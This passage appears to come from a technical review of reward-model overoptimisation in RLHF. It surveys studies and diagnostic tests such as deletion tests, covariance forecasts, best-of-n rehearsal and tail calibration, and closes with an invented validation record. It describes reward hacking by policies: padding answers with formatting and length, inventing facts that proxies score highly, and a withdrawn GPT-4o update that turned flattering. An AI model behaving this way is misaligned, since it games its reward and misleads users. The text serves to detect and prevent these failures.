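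Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues propose that the attainable gain is proportional to √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The K term comes from a separate argument that limits the gain at a given K to √(2K) standard deviations.

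To test the effect of data, they increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached for n up to 8,192. For their 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation and √M only 80.3%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for that proxy hardly distinguish it from √(log M). If the √(log M) rule holds, the useful KL divergence grows with log M, and doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 nats. They did not train a policy, and their theory predicts a ceiling on the gain but not the decline after the peak.

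### New comparisons between rounds

If errors are concentrated where the policy has moved beyond the training data, one remedy is to collect comparisons there. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit. If a total distance d is split equally over k rounds, each with a new reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, the final gold reward is b d log k higher than with a single round.

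Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labelled the pairs. A new proxy reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters learned from the labels, and the policy then trained against it with PPO. Over-optimisation decreased over the four rounds but did not disappear, and for most methods the gains shrank after the third round.

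The main choice was which comparisons to use for training each new reward model. Using those from all rounds gave much higher gold rewards than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample from every round. This may be partly because the combined dataset had four times as many comparisons by the last round. Restarting each policy run from the supervised model was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Continuing from an earlier trained policy often failed to undo early over-optimisation, even though the new reward model's training data included that policy's responses.

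### Accuracy as a predictor of the result

Wen and colleagues tested whether a more accurate reward model leads to a better policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels reversed. Each model in turn served as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gold reward gained by optimising the proxy with the gain from optimising the gold reward directly.

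RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-n results and 0.61 with PPO results. Proxies with similar accuracy could lead to very different results. Under some gold rewards, the best-of-n curves hardly fell, while under others nearly all of them fell. Calibration error had almost no predictive value, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require a reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses to each question in mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other areas. The models' benchmark scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose.

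RewardBench 2 scores were much less informative for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO, and a comparable DPO model averaged 60.3. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark gave policies about as good as the DPO model. Some of the top-scoring reward models produced much worse policies because they came from a different lineage than the policy.

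Sharing a pretrained model with the policy does not ensure that a reward model will work well in PPO. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for training the Tulu 3 8B policy, even though both models descend from the same Llama base. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used for PPO. The gap remained at a lower KL coefficient. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to one's own base model, rather than using the published checkpoint.

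In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) trained one language model against several reward models and had people vote on the resulting policies in Chatbot Arena. Among leading reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse policies.

| | Reward models | Optimisation | Measure of the result | Relation to benchmark accuracy |
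|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 from one base model | Best-of-n | Another of the ten reward models | Rank correlation 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | The same 10 | PPO | Another of the ten reward models | Rank correlation 0.61 |
| Malik and colleagues | 113 of widely varying quality | Best-of-16 | Task benchmarks | Correlation 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 from several lineages | PPO | Task benchmarks | Flat above about 50 points |
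| Frick and colleagues | Leading models | Full RLHF training | Human votes | Negative |

Most of the disagreement can be traced to how the studies were designed. Best-of-16 stays within 1.84 nats of a fixed policy and uses only the order of the scores, which is what accuracy measures. PPO moves further away and also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. All of Wen and colleagues' reward models came from the same model as the policy, so a difference in lineage could not have weakened the correlation they found for PPO. A sample that includes poor reward models also produces a high correlation easily, while among the leading models, the effect of small differences in accuracy is harder to separate from everything else that affects training. The original RewardBench may also have become less useful as developers tuned their models to it. Malik and colleagues suspect this because the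 old and new benchmarks agreed less well for other developers' reward models than for their own.

Frick and colleagues' benchmark includes a test closer to optimisation. For each of 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, they sampled 32 responses from one model and measured how often the response the reward model scored highest among the first K was correct. On programming problems, this share fell for many reward models as K grew. An average across subjects can hide such a weakness. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward ordered 70% of pairs correctly on general knowledge but only 49% on programming, slightly worse than guessing.

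### Accurate reward models that train a policy slowly

A reward model can also fail without rewarding anything bad, if it gives nearly the same score to every response the policy is likely to write. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two responses. The gradient of its expected score with respect to the log-odds of the better response is p(1 − p)Δ, where p is that response's probability and Δ is the score gap between the two. A reward model with a gap of 1 gives a gradient of 0.25, and one with a gap of 0.01 gives 0.0025. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the policy initially changes a hundred times more slowly under the second.

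*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version. The time that policy-gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the within-prompt variance of the scores under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. If V is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. When V is small, the gradient and the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly. The bound applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

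Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would increase V, so the result matters most for reward models that are already on a common scale. A reward model can have a wide spread of scores overall and still barely separate the responses of one particular policy, so the best reward model can differ from policy to policy. Razin and colleagues also prove this for a simplified policy in which every response has its own adjustable parameter.

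In their main experiment, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy trained with RLOO, and ArmoRM supplied the gold reward. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback. They also compressed the gaps in the gold reward without changing its order, which gave a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance. All the reward models were on a common scale:

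| Reward model | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on UltraFeedback responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

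The compressed gold reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For roughly the first two epochs, training on one proxy raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one epoch, within-prompt variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the increase in gold reward, compared with −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's responses. An average of variance and accuracy (measured on both kinds of response) had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had deliberately made accurate but slow to improve the policy.

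A reward model needs accuracy as well as high variance. In a second experiment with published reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in proxy reward for every policy, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increase in gold reward. With longer training in the main experiment, the gold reward levelled off sooner when policies were trained on the proxies than when they were trained on the gold reward, and sometimes it fell. Slow training is not a problem in best-of-n sampling, where a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

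Ordinary validation data can be very misleading, as the first and third rows of the table show. Of the five proxies Razin and colleagues tested, the one trained only on UltraFeedback responses was the most accurate on that kind of response and the least accurate on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from measuring accuracy on responses from the model they were optimising, but their reward models differed only in label noise, which probably affects accuracy on all responses in much the same way. Razin and colleagues trained their reward models on different kinds of response, so accuracy on one kind did not carry over to the other.

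### Reward models that agree on validation pairs but not on new responses

Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that reward models trained on the same data, with similar accuracy on held-out pairs, could give very different scores to an optimised policy's responses. The validation pairs were not enough to determine how the models would score unfamiliar text, so training a policy to score well under one model did not reliably raise its score under another.

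Such disagreement suggests averaging the scores of several reward models as a remedy. In the earlier bell-curve example, averaging five models with independent errors would raise the true quality of the best-of-16 winner from 1.25 to 1.61. If any two models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, the result would be only 1.40, and adding more models could not raise it above 1.44, because averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

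Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced over-optimisation, and that they worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning. Some exploitation remained because the members had similar errors. Using the lowest score in the ensemble is more cautious than averaging. Wolf and colleagues included this method because averaging had brought only limited improvements in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Taking the lowest score still fails when all the models overrate the same response.

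### Length, formatting and agreement

Reward models trained on the same preferences are likely to share errors that come from the data. If longer answers are usually better in the training pairs, every member of an ensemble can learn to reward length. Gao and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. Length may correlate with quality only because informative answers tend to be long, so adding words without information raises the score but not the quality. Or length may improve answers up to a point, and the reward model keeps rewarding it past that point. They had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

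Length is a poor guide to correctness. In a comparison by Frick and colleagues, a baseline that prefers the longer response chose the correct answer in 46% of pairs overall and only 31% on programming problems. A reward model that has learned from general conversations to favour length would therefore often push a coding policy towards incorrect answers.

Accuracy may not reveal how strongly a reward model favours length. In Hong and colleagues' 2025 experiments, policies trained with two reward models of similar accuracy differed greatly in response length, and Verhoeven and colleagues found in 2026 that reward models relied on length when judging unseen pairs. Correcting for length may not be enough, since the policy can exploit other errors. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction changed the trade-off between KL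 divergence and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. It also found that smaller models, and models held closer to the reference policy, extrapolated more strongly from length.

Formatting can work the same way. Headings and lists make many answers easier to read, so labellers may prefer answers that use them, but a policy can add them to answers that do not need them. The policy in Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiments added much more formatting when the reward model gave formatted answers higher scores.

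Agreement with the user is harder to detect, because a person who holds a mistaken belief may sincerely prefer the answer that confirms it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting this behaviour. Offline evaluations and early tests with users had looked good. The case does not isolate a fault in a Bradley-Terry model, because thumbs ratings are not pairwise comparisons and the update combined several changes. But pairwise labels can carry a related bias, such as the preference for compliance over refusal that Verhoeven and colleagues' reward models readily generalised.

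## Testing the reward model on the policy's own responses

Optimisation exploits a reward model's errors on the policy's own text, so a developer can sample a pool of the policy's responses before the first update and test the reward model on them. Wang and colleagues, in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, drew 16 responses to each of 200 prompts, using the same chat template and length limit as the later training run. Some tests need only the reward model's scores for the pool, while others also need a gold reward or a label for each response.

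Suppose a policy gives only four responses to a prompt, each with probability one quarter, and the developer is thinking of replacing an old reward model with a new one:

| Response | Headings | Old score | New score | Change in score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| B | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| C | 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| D | 6 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

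### The spread of scores on each prompt

To measure within-prompt variance, the developer normalises the scores with fixed constants, computes their variance for each prompt and averages over prompts. The average here is 0.075 for the old model and 0.010 for the new one. If the whole pool showed the same difference, RLOO training would start much more slowly under the new model, by the result Razin and colleagues proved.

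It is a warning sign if a reward model's scores for responses to the same prompt vary far less than another reward model's scores on the same scale. Another is a large share of prompts on which nearly all responses get the same score, which the average variance across prompts can hide. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, so the developer should measure the variance before that step. High variance does not show that the scores are accurate.

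### The deletion test

The deletion test measures how much one feature adds to the score. For example, the developer takes responses with headings, removes the heading marks by a fixed rule, keeps the other text, and scores both versions. Wang and colleagues call the average drop in score the feature's "price". If the proxy reward drops much more than the gold reward, the policy can raise its score by adding the feature without an equal gain in quality.

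They removed formatting from 18,537 responses and measured these drops, in standard deviations:

| Removed | Drop in proxy reward | Drop in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| Headings and bold | 0.174 | 0.313 |
| List markers | 0.028 | 0.044 |
| Both | 0.485 | 0.216 |

Removing either feature alone lowered the gold reward more than the proxy reward, so neither looks suspicious by itself. Removing both lowered the proxy reward more than twice as much as the gold reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that the two features substitute for each other in this reward model, so either one preserves most of the score. However, removing both also merged the lines of each list into a paragraph, and the lost line breaks may explain part of the larger drop.

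The policies and gold reward come from Wang and colleagues' *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, which uses policies and proxy reward models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The paper defines "rent" as the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and measures how much of the growth in rent during training disappears when rules delete particular features. Deleting formatting removed 35% of the growth when a Qwen policy trained against a Qwen reward model, but at most 4% under a Llama reward model. A list of suspicious features from one reward model may therefore not suit another.

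Deletion rules need checking by hand. The researchers read 110 rewritten responses, tightened several rules and then read 71 more. Under the final rules, 13% of the sentences removed as disclaimers were not disclaimers. A larger limitation is that many faults can't be deleted cleanly. All eight rules together accounted for only 6% to 30% of the growth in rent, and none could detect an invented fact.

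### Forecasting the effect of an edit

A developer who edits a reward model, by retraining it or adding a penalty, usually learns the effect only from a policy-training run. The forecasting method needs only a pool of responses and the scores of both reward models. It follows from a small update that reweights each response by its reward:

π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(a r(x, y)) / Z(x)

This has the form of the optimal policy given earlier, with the current policy in place of the reference policy and a small step size a in place of 1/β. For small a, exp(a r) is close to 1 + a r and Z(x) is close to 1 + a E[r], so

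π′(y|x) ≈ π(y|x) × [1 + a (r(x, y) − E[r])]

Multiplying both sides by a feature f, such as the number of headings, and summing over responses gives

E′[f] − E[f] ≈ a (E[f r] − E[f] E[r]) = a Cov(f, r)

The feature increases if, among responses to the same prompt, those with more of it score higher. If one copy of the policy trains on the new reward model and another on the old, the amount of the feature in their responses differs after the step by a Cov(f, r_new − r_old). The developer averages this covariance over prompts.

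In the table, the average number of headings is 3 and the average change in score is 0.2. The deviations are −3, −1, 1 and 3 for headings, and −0.2, 0, −0.1 and 0.3 for the change in score. Their products are 0.6, 0, −0.1 and 0.9, which average 0.35. With a = 0.1, the policy should end the step with an average of 0.035 more headings under the new model than under the old one. Exact reweighting gives averages of 2.990 under the new model and 2.955 under the old one, a difference of 0.035.

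The number of headings falls under both reward models, but more slowly under the new one. The forecast is for the difference between the two training runs, so a positive value does not mean that the feature will grow. Using the gold score in place of headings gives a covariance of −0.0625, a warning that quality will be lower under the new model than under the old one. For GRPO, the developer first divides each model's scores by their standard deviation on that prompt.

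### The 54 training runs

To test the rule on known edits, Wang and colleagues repeatedly retrained a proxy on the same 5,997 pairs, changing only the soft labels. Many pairs compared a response with a copy that lacked one of four features: headings and bold, list markers, a closing summary, or a list of external resources. In a placebo model, each label was σ(Δ), where Δ was the original proxy's score gap, so training should change nothing. They labelled the pairs about headings σ(Δ + 4) to make headings more valuable and σ(Δ − 4) to make them less valuable. Eight edited models combined such changes to all four features.

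The researchers took six policies that had already been trained for 600 steps and trained each for 50 more steps on the placebo. Starting from each resulting policy, they then trained for 200 steps against each of the nine reward models separately, for 54 runs in total. They fixed every forecast and the analysis plan before the first run.

One edit raised the value of closing summaries, and another lowered the value of headings. Responses reached the length limit 48% of the time under the first edit and 30% under the second, so a rule set in advance excluded both from the main analysis. The other six edits, with four features each, gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same sign for all six policies, and all 20 had gone in the predicted direction by steps 160 to 200.

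For headings, list markers and length, the covariance explained 82% of the standardised change relative to the placebo. A rival predictor explained 50%. It multiplies the change in each feature's deletion price by the covariance between features:

predicted change in f_k = κ Σ_j Cov(f_k, f_j) Δp_j

Here Δp_j is the change in the score lost by deleting one unit of feature j, and κ is a fitted coefficient. The rival formula also predicted the direction of all 20 changes correctly, so the covariance was better only at predicting their sizes. This advantage came almost entirely from length, where the covariance explained 84% of the change and the rival 7%. The deletion measure is not defined for length. An edit that favours headings may also raise the scores of the longer responses that contain them, and only the full difference in scores includes this effect.

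The 82% figure depends on one coefficient per feature, which the researchers fitted after the runs, so the forecasts predicted the pattern of changes but not their absolute size. The result also depends on which features are included. In an unplanned comparison that left out length and used one shared coefficient, the rival explained 69% and the covariance 38%.

A stricter test reused the fitted coefficients when better reward models replaced the proxy in three real upgrades. The covariance predicted all seven stable directions and explained 66% of the change. When the factorial runs were repeated with GRPO, it predicted all 22 stable directions and explained 75% of the change, compared with 55% for the rival. All this evidence comes from one 1.7-billion-parameter policy family.

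The fitted coefficients lay between 41 and 49, while the exact optimum at β = 0.005 implies a coefficient of 1/β = 200. After 200 steps, the policies had therefore made at most a quarter of the change that the first-order rule predicts at the optimum. In longer runs, the response to a higher reward for formatting levelled off as if β were about 0.0065 above its setting. A later experiment estimated this difference at 0.0029 when the reward was raised and zero when it was lowered. Forecasts of a change's eventual size are therefore much less reliable than forecasts of its direction.

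### When the forecast of quality reversed

The same covariance can forecast rent if f is replaced by the proxy reward minus the gold reward. The rank correlation between the forecast and observed rankings of the six edits was 0.94 over steps 20 to 30, but had fallen to −0.77 by steps 160 to 200.

The edit that was forecast to reduce rent the most made headings less valuable and list markers more valuable. It did reduce rent early on, by 0.029 standard deviations, but by the end it had increased rent by 0.23, more than any other edit, mostly because the gold reward fell. A trial run of 30 steps would have misled the developer in the same way as the forecast.

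The ranking also reversed in a repeat that equalised the spread of scores within each prompt and in another that used GRPO, so a difference in scale does not explain the reversal. The policies whose rent rose most had usually moved furthest from their starting points, especially after edits that lowered the reward for headings. Distance may therefore explain the reversal, but this explanation was proposed after the results were known. In a later test, policies again moved further when the reward for headings was lowered than when it was raised, but moving further did not consistently go with a larger fall in the gold reward.

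The three real upgrades kept their order until step 200. Rent fell under all three, and it fell most under the Qwen reward model trained on 80,000 pairs. None of the upgrades made headings less valuable. This fits the proposed explanation, but three upgrades are a small sample.

Wang and colleagues also applied the formula to 13 earlier changes to the reward, such as length penalties, whose outcomes they already knew. Its rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.99 with the actual effects on rent, but only 0.28 to 0.51 with the effects on the gold reward. Rent can shrink because the proxy reward falls, so lower rent does not by itself mean better responses.

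### Rehearsing optimisation with best-of-n

A best-of-n curve can serve as a cheap rehearsal of policy training. The developer samples N responses per prompt and scores them with the proxy and with a second judge whose errors should differ from the proxy's. It isn't necessary to draw new groups for each n. If rank 1 is the lowest proxy score, the response at rank i wins a random group of n with probability

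C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from m. The numerator counts the groups in which the other n − 1 responses all come from lower ranks. Weighting the judge's scores by these probabilities gives the exact expected result for the pool. For the four responses above and the old reward model, the curves are:

| n | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.675 |
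| 2 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.975 | 0.925 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.900 |

The proxy reward keeps rising, but the gold reward peaks at n = 3, because response A has the highest proxy score and response C has the highest gold score. The warning sign is a gold reward that flattens or falls while the proxy reward rises. If both scores are on the same scale, the developer can also track what share of the proxy gain has no matching gold gain.

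In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues drew 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. At n = 64, the unmatched share averaged 42% for reward models trained on 5,000 pairs, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000. The rehearsal clearly separated weak reward models from stronger ones. It was less exact about what reinforcement learning would do:

| Policy and reward model | Unmatched share, best-of-n at 4 nats | RL at 4 nats | RL at step 600 |
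|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen and Qwen | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| Qwen and Llama | 0.28 | −0.14 | 0.43 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Llama and Llama | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.66 |

The Llama policies had the larger shares both in the rehearsal and at the end of training, but four pairings are little evidence for a general rule. Best-of-n can only choose among responses that the policy already writes. The rent from formatting did not grow under best-of-n, but during reinforcement learning the Qwen policy learned to add formatting until formatting accounted for about a third of the rent. Even at n = 256, the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is at most 4.5 nats, while the trained policies ended between 112 and 261 nats from their starting points.

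### Tail calibration

As n grows, the best-of-n curve depends on an ever smaller group of top-scoring responses. At n = 64, the top 1% supply about 47% of the winners. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, propose a measure confined to this region. Let Q(u) be the average true quality of responses at score percentile u for their prompt, and let μ be the average quality of all responses. The best-of-n result is then

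V(n) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du

The tail excess is the average of Q(u) − μ over the percentiles above a threshold τ. To estimate it, the developer ranks the responses to each prompt by score and subtracts the average quality of the whole pool from the average quality of the responses above τ. A negative result means the highest-scoring responses are worse on average than random ones. Like best-of-n, the measure uses the scores only to rank responses.

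Gui and colleagues used the checkable responses published by Frick and colleagues, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four policies. They tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks (65 combinations) and compared the correctness of the four highest-scoring responses with the average. Six combinations had a negative tail excess, all on the programming task. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell by 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. With three others, including Nemotron-340B, a single random response was better than any selection.

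They then split the prompts in half. If the tail excess was negative on one half, they chose the best limit for n on that half and tested it on the other. The limits raised correctness by 9.2 percentage points in the six bad combinations, compared with always using n = 32. A softer form of selection, which gives lower-ranked responses some chance of being chosen, raised correctness by almost as much.

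Ordinary ranking accuracy was nearly as good as tail excess at separating out the problem cases. The area under the ROC curve (1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for guessing) was 0.983 for tail excess and 0.972 for accuracy, and the interval for the difference included zero. Tail excess is more useful for choosing n because it comes from the region that selection uses.

An error in the scoring set-up may also cause a warning. When Gui and colleagues gave a Tulu reward model mathematics answers without their questions, the best n fell from 64 to 4. When they replaced each question with a fixed mask and kept the chat template, they found no statistically supported decline, so the broken template may have mattered more than the missing question.

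A positive tail excess does not guarantee that a larger n is safe. In the four-response example, the top response has a gold score 0.225 above the average, yet the curve falls from n = 3 to n = 4. A pool also cannot show what happens at values of n larger than the pool. The one-in-1,000 fault in the earlier example dominated at n = 1,000, but Gui and colleagues prove that a fault this rare can change the best-of-32 result by at most about 3% of the full range of quality.

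### A failure that scores almost as well as success

Tail calibration needs a measure of quality but does not distinguish between kinds of failure. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows why the kind can matter, using reward models that score a robot's actions from camera images. In one task, the robot had to open the middle drawer but sometimes opened the upper one. The reward model Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an area under the curve of 0.850, but was close to guessing, at 0.539, when the only failures included were those where the robot opened the wrong drawer.

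The average hid this because most failures achieved very little and scored low. The score for other failures below follows from the published averages:

| Outcome | Share before training | Mean score | Change after training on Robometer | Change after training on true completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | +10.2 points | +13.9 points |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | +10.9 points | +1.6 points |
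| Other failure | 68.7% | about 0.18 | −21.1 points | −15.5 points |

Someone who watched only the success rate would have seen an improvement. The covariance rule explains both increases. If f is 1 for one kind of outcome and 0 for all others, then

Cov(f, r) = p × (average score of that outcome − average score of all outcomes)

where p is the outcome's share. The average over all outcomes was 0.32, so wrong-drawer failures were due to become more common even though they scored slightly below successes.

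Luo and colleagues turn this into a check. The developer samples responses from the initial policy, labels the kinds of failure, and compares each kind's mean score with that of the outcomes it competes with. A higher mean for the failure is a warning sign. The check's prediction was correct in all nine of their studies, and in seven they made it before training. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, compared with 5,040 attempts in a single training run. However, identifying the competing outcomes takes judgement. In a cube-stacking task, the policy chose between two positions, so the relevant comparison was with successful stacks, not all attempts.

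*Rent-Seeking Language Models* reports a similar result in text, using questions about laws, novels and towns that do not exist. The Qwen reward model scored the two supervised policies' responses with invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above those that honestly expressed uncertainty. After the policies were trained against this reward model, the fabrication rate rose from 83% to 97% in one and from 95% to 100% in the other.

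Such a comparison can wrongly predict the effect of training. On the Llama policy's responses, the Llama reward model scored invented details 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet training cut fabrication from 95% to 30%. The policy had largely stopped answering factual questions and typically explained how to look the answer up instead. Comparing two kinds of response is not enough when the policy can switch to a third, and this kind of check also misses failures that nobody thought to label.

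### Why the tests expire

All these results describe the policy that supplied the pool, and they can change during training. Wang and colleagues recomputed the covariance for formatting after 400 steps of training with a reward model that made formatting less valuable. At β = 0.02, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled. At β = 0.005, it had changed sign, so the same reward model now favoured formatting relative to the placebo. The result of the deletion test can change just as much. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, formatting's share of the growth in rent for the Qwen policy went from −20% at step 100 to 35% at step 600.

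Fresh samples can also mislead, as Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, demonstrate for models that check one requirement of a task. Suppose a mathematics answer succeeds only if it is correct and in the right format. A perfect format checker always scores successes above format failures, but it cannot separate them from well-formatted wrong answers. If the latter make up a share q of all failures, the checker's area under the curve is

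(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2

As the policy learned the format, q rose from 0.16 to 0.96, and the perfect checker's result fell from 0.92 to 0.52. A developer might take this fall as a sign of damage and retrain the checker on new responses, which contain almost no format failures. In an experiment with short texts, a checker retrained with only eight failures of the kind it was meant to detect reached 0.545, even though the labels were correct.

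Cieślak and Łubiński studied single-requirement checkers, not Bradley-Terry models, but with both, old failures disappear from the policy's responses as it improves. Once a policy has stopped writing empty answers, for example, its new responses cannot show whether the reward model would still score empty answers low. The developer should therefore keep a fixed set of earlier failures and test the reward model on it alongside each new pool of responses.

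No study here establishes how often to repeat the tests. In the factorial runs, rent usually rose only after step 50, so a single test at the start would have missed the rise. It is reasonable to repeat the tests early in training, whenever the KL divergence has grown substantially, and after any change to the reward model, prompts or sampling settings. A sudden change in response length, formatting or refusals is also a reason to retest.

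The share of responses that a fixed threshold selects can also change during training. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, one rule sent a response to the gold reward model when two proxy reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. The researchers set this threshold to select 5% of the initial policy's responses, but over training it selected 8.2%.

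## The validation record and the decision to use the model

Each test described so far applies to one set of weights, used in one way. A validation record collects the results so that someone outside the work can tell which reward model the developer tested, on what, and why the developer accepted or rejected it. That person may be a colleague who wants to reuse the model a year later, or someone investigating why a policy has started to write badly.

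### What the record contains

The following fields are a recommendation based on the failures described earlier:

- Hashes of the weights, tokenizer and chat template, because a change to any of these can change every score. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and altering the file gives a different code.
- The data sources and the split rule, so that others can check whether training and test prompts overlap.
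- The random seed and the number of epochs. Average scores differed widely between seeds in Huang and colleagues' runs, and Cohere's reward models collapsed on a second epoch.
- The normalisation constants and the responses that produced them, since the constants suit only responses sampled in the same way.
- The results of the checks for finite, reproducible and correctly signed scores, with the numerical precision and software versions.
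- Accuracy with intervals, by category and by split, because a good average can hide a category in which the model does no better than guessing.
- Results on the policy's own samples, which held-out accuracy does not reliably predict.
- The intended policy, prompts and KL coefficient β, which define the use that the developer approved.
- Known biases, such as a preference for length, so that whoever trains the policy knows what to watch for.
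- The decision, the reasons for it, and the name of the person who made it, so that others know whom to ask.

The record needs hashes as well as the model's name, because a repository can change while its name stays the same. The public repository for one Skywork reward model had nine commits (saved changes) under a single name. The latest commit updated the model's description. Because an update like this changes the commit hash even if the weights stay the same, the weights need their own hash.

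Datasets also need version numbers. Skywork deleted 4,957 pairs, about 6% of its preference dataset, to remove the overlap with RewardBench. The RewardBench score of a model trained on this dataset is therefore hard to interpret unless the record names the version used.

The data field should also record who labelled the pairs and under what conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long periods of distressing work could shift many labellers' choices in the same direction, and more labels collected under the same conditions would not average out the shift. They offer this as a hypothesis and have not shown that it happens. It is hard to check because preference datasets often lack labeller identifiers and usually omit details such as workload and breaks.

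### An invented record of a refused model

In this invented record, the developer rejects the reward model even though it orders 74% of held-out pairs correctly, about as often as InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Model | RM-7, 8 billion parameters, bfloat16 with a float32 head |
| Hashes | Weights 9f3c…, tokenizer 41d0…, template c87e… |
| Data | 60,000 pairs from 20,000 prompts, three ranked responses each, 35 contracted labellers |
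| Split | By prompt, 90% training and 10% held out, near-duplicates kept together |
| Training | Seed 17, one epoch |
| Normalisation | Mean 4.12, standard deviation 1.87, from 32,000 reference-policy responses (64 to each of 500 prompts) |
| Finite scores | Passed on the probe set and all 32,000 responses |
| Correct sign | Passed: the better response received the larger final reward in all 20 obvious pairs |
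| Reproducible scores | Passed: largest difference between training and serving code 0.02, limit 0.05 |
| Accuracy, new prompts | 74.2% ± 1.3 overall; general 76.0% ± 1.7, coding 73.0% ± 3.0, safety 70.0% ± 3.1 |
| Accuracy, new prompts and new response model | 69.5% ± 2.8 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.31 on standardised scores |
| Best-of-n, proxy reward | +0.57 at n = 4, +0.98 at n = 16 |
| Best-of-n, gold reward | +0.21 at n = 4, +0.08 at n = 16; change −0.13 ± 0.05 |
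| Known bias | Accuracy 81% when people chose the longer response, 62% when they chose the shorter |
| Intended use | RLOO training of an 8-billion-parameter policy on the same mix of prompts, β = 0.02 on standardised scores |
| Rule set before testing | Gold reward at n = 16 must be at least as high as at n = 4 |
| Decision | Refused on 14 September 2026 by A. Novak, who did not train the model |
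| Reason | The rule failed. Many coding winners at n = 16 call library functions that do not exist |

Going from the best of 4 responses to the best of 16 raised the proxy reward by 0.41 and lowered the gold reward by 0.13. Policy training would probably continue both trends much further. The refusal applies only to the intended use. The gold reward was above its starting level with the best of 4, so the developer could still consider using the model to pick the best of four drafts, with a separate record for that use.

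### Conditions that must hold and results to weigh

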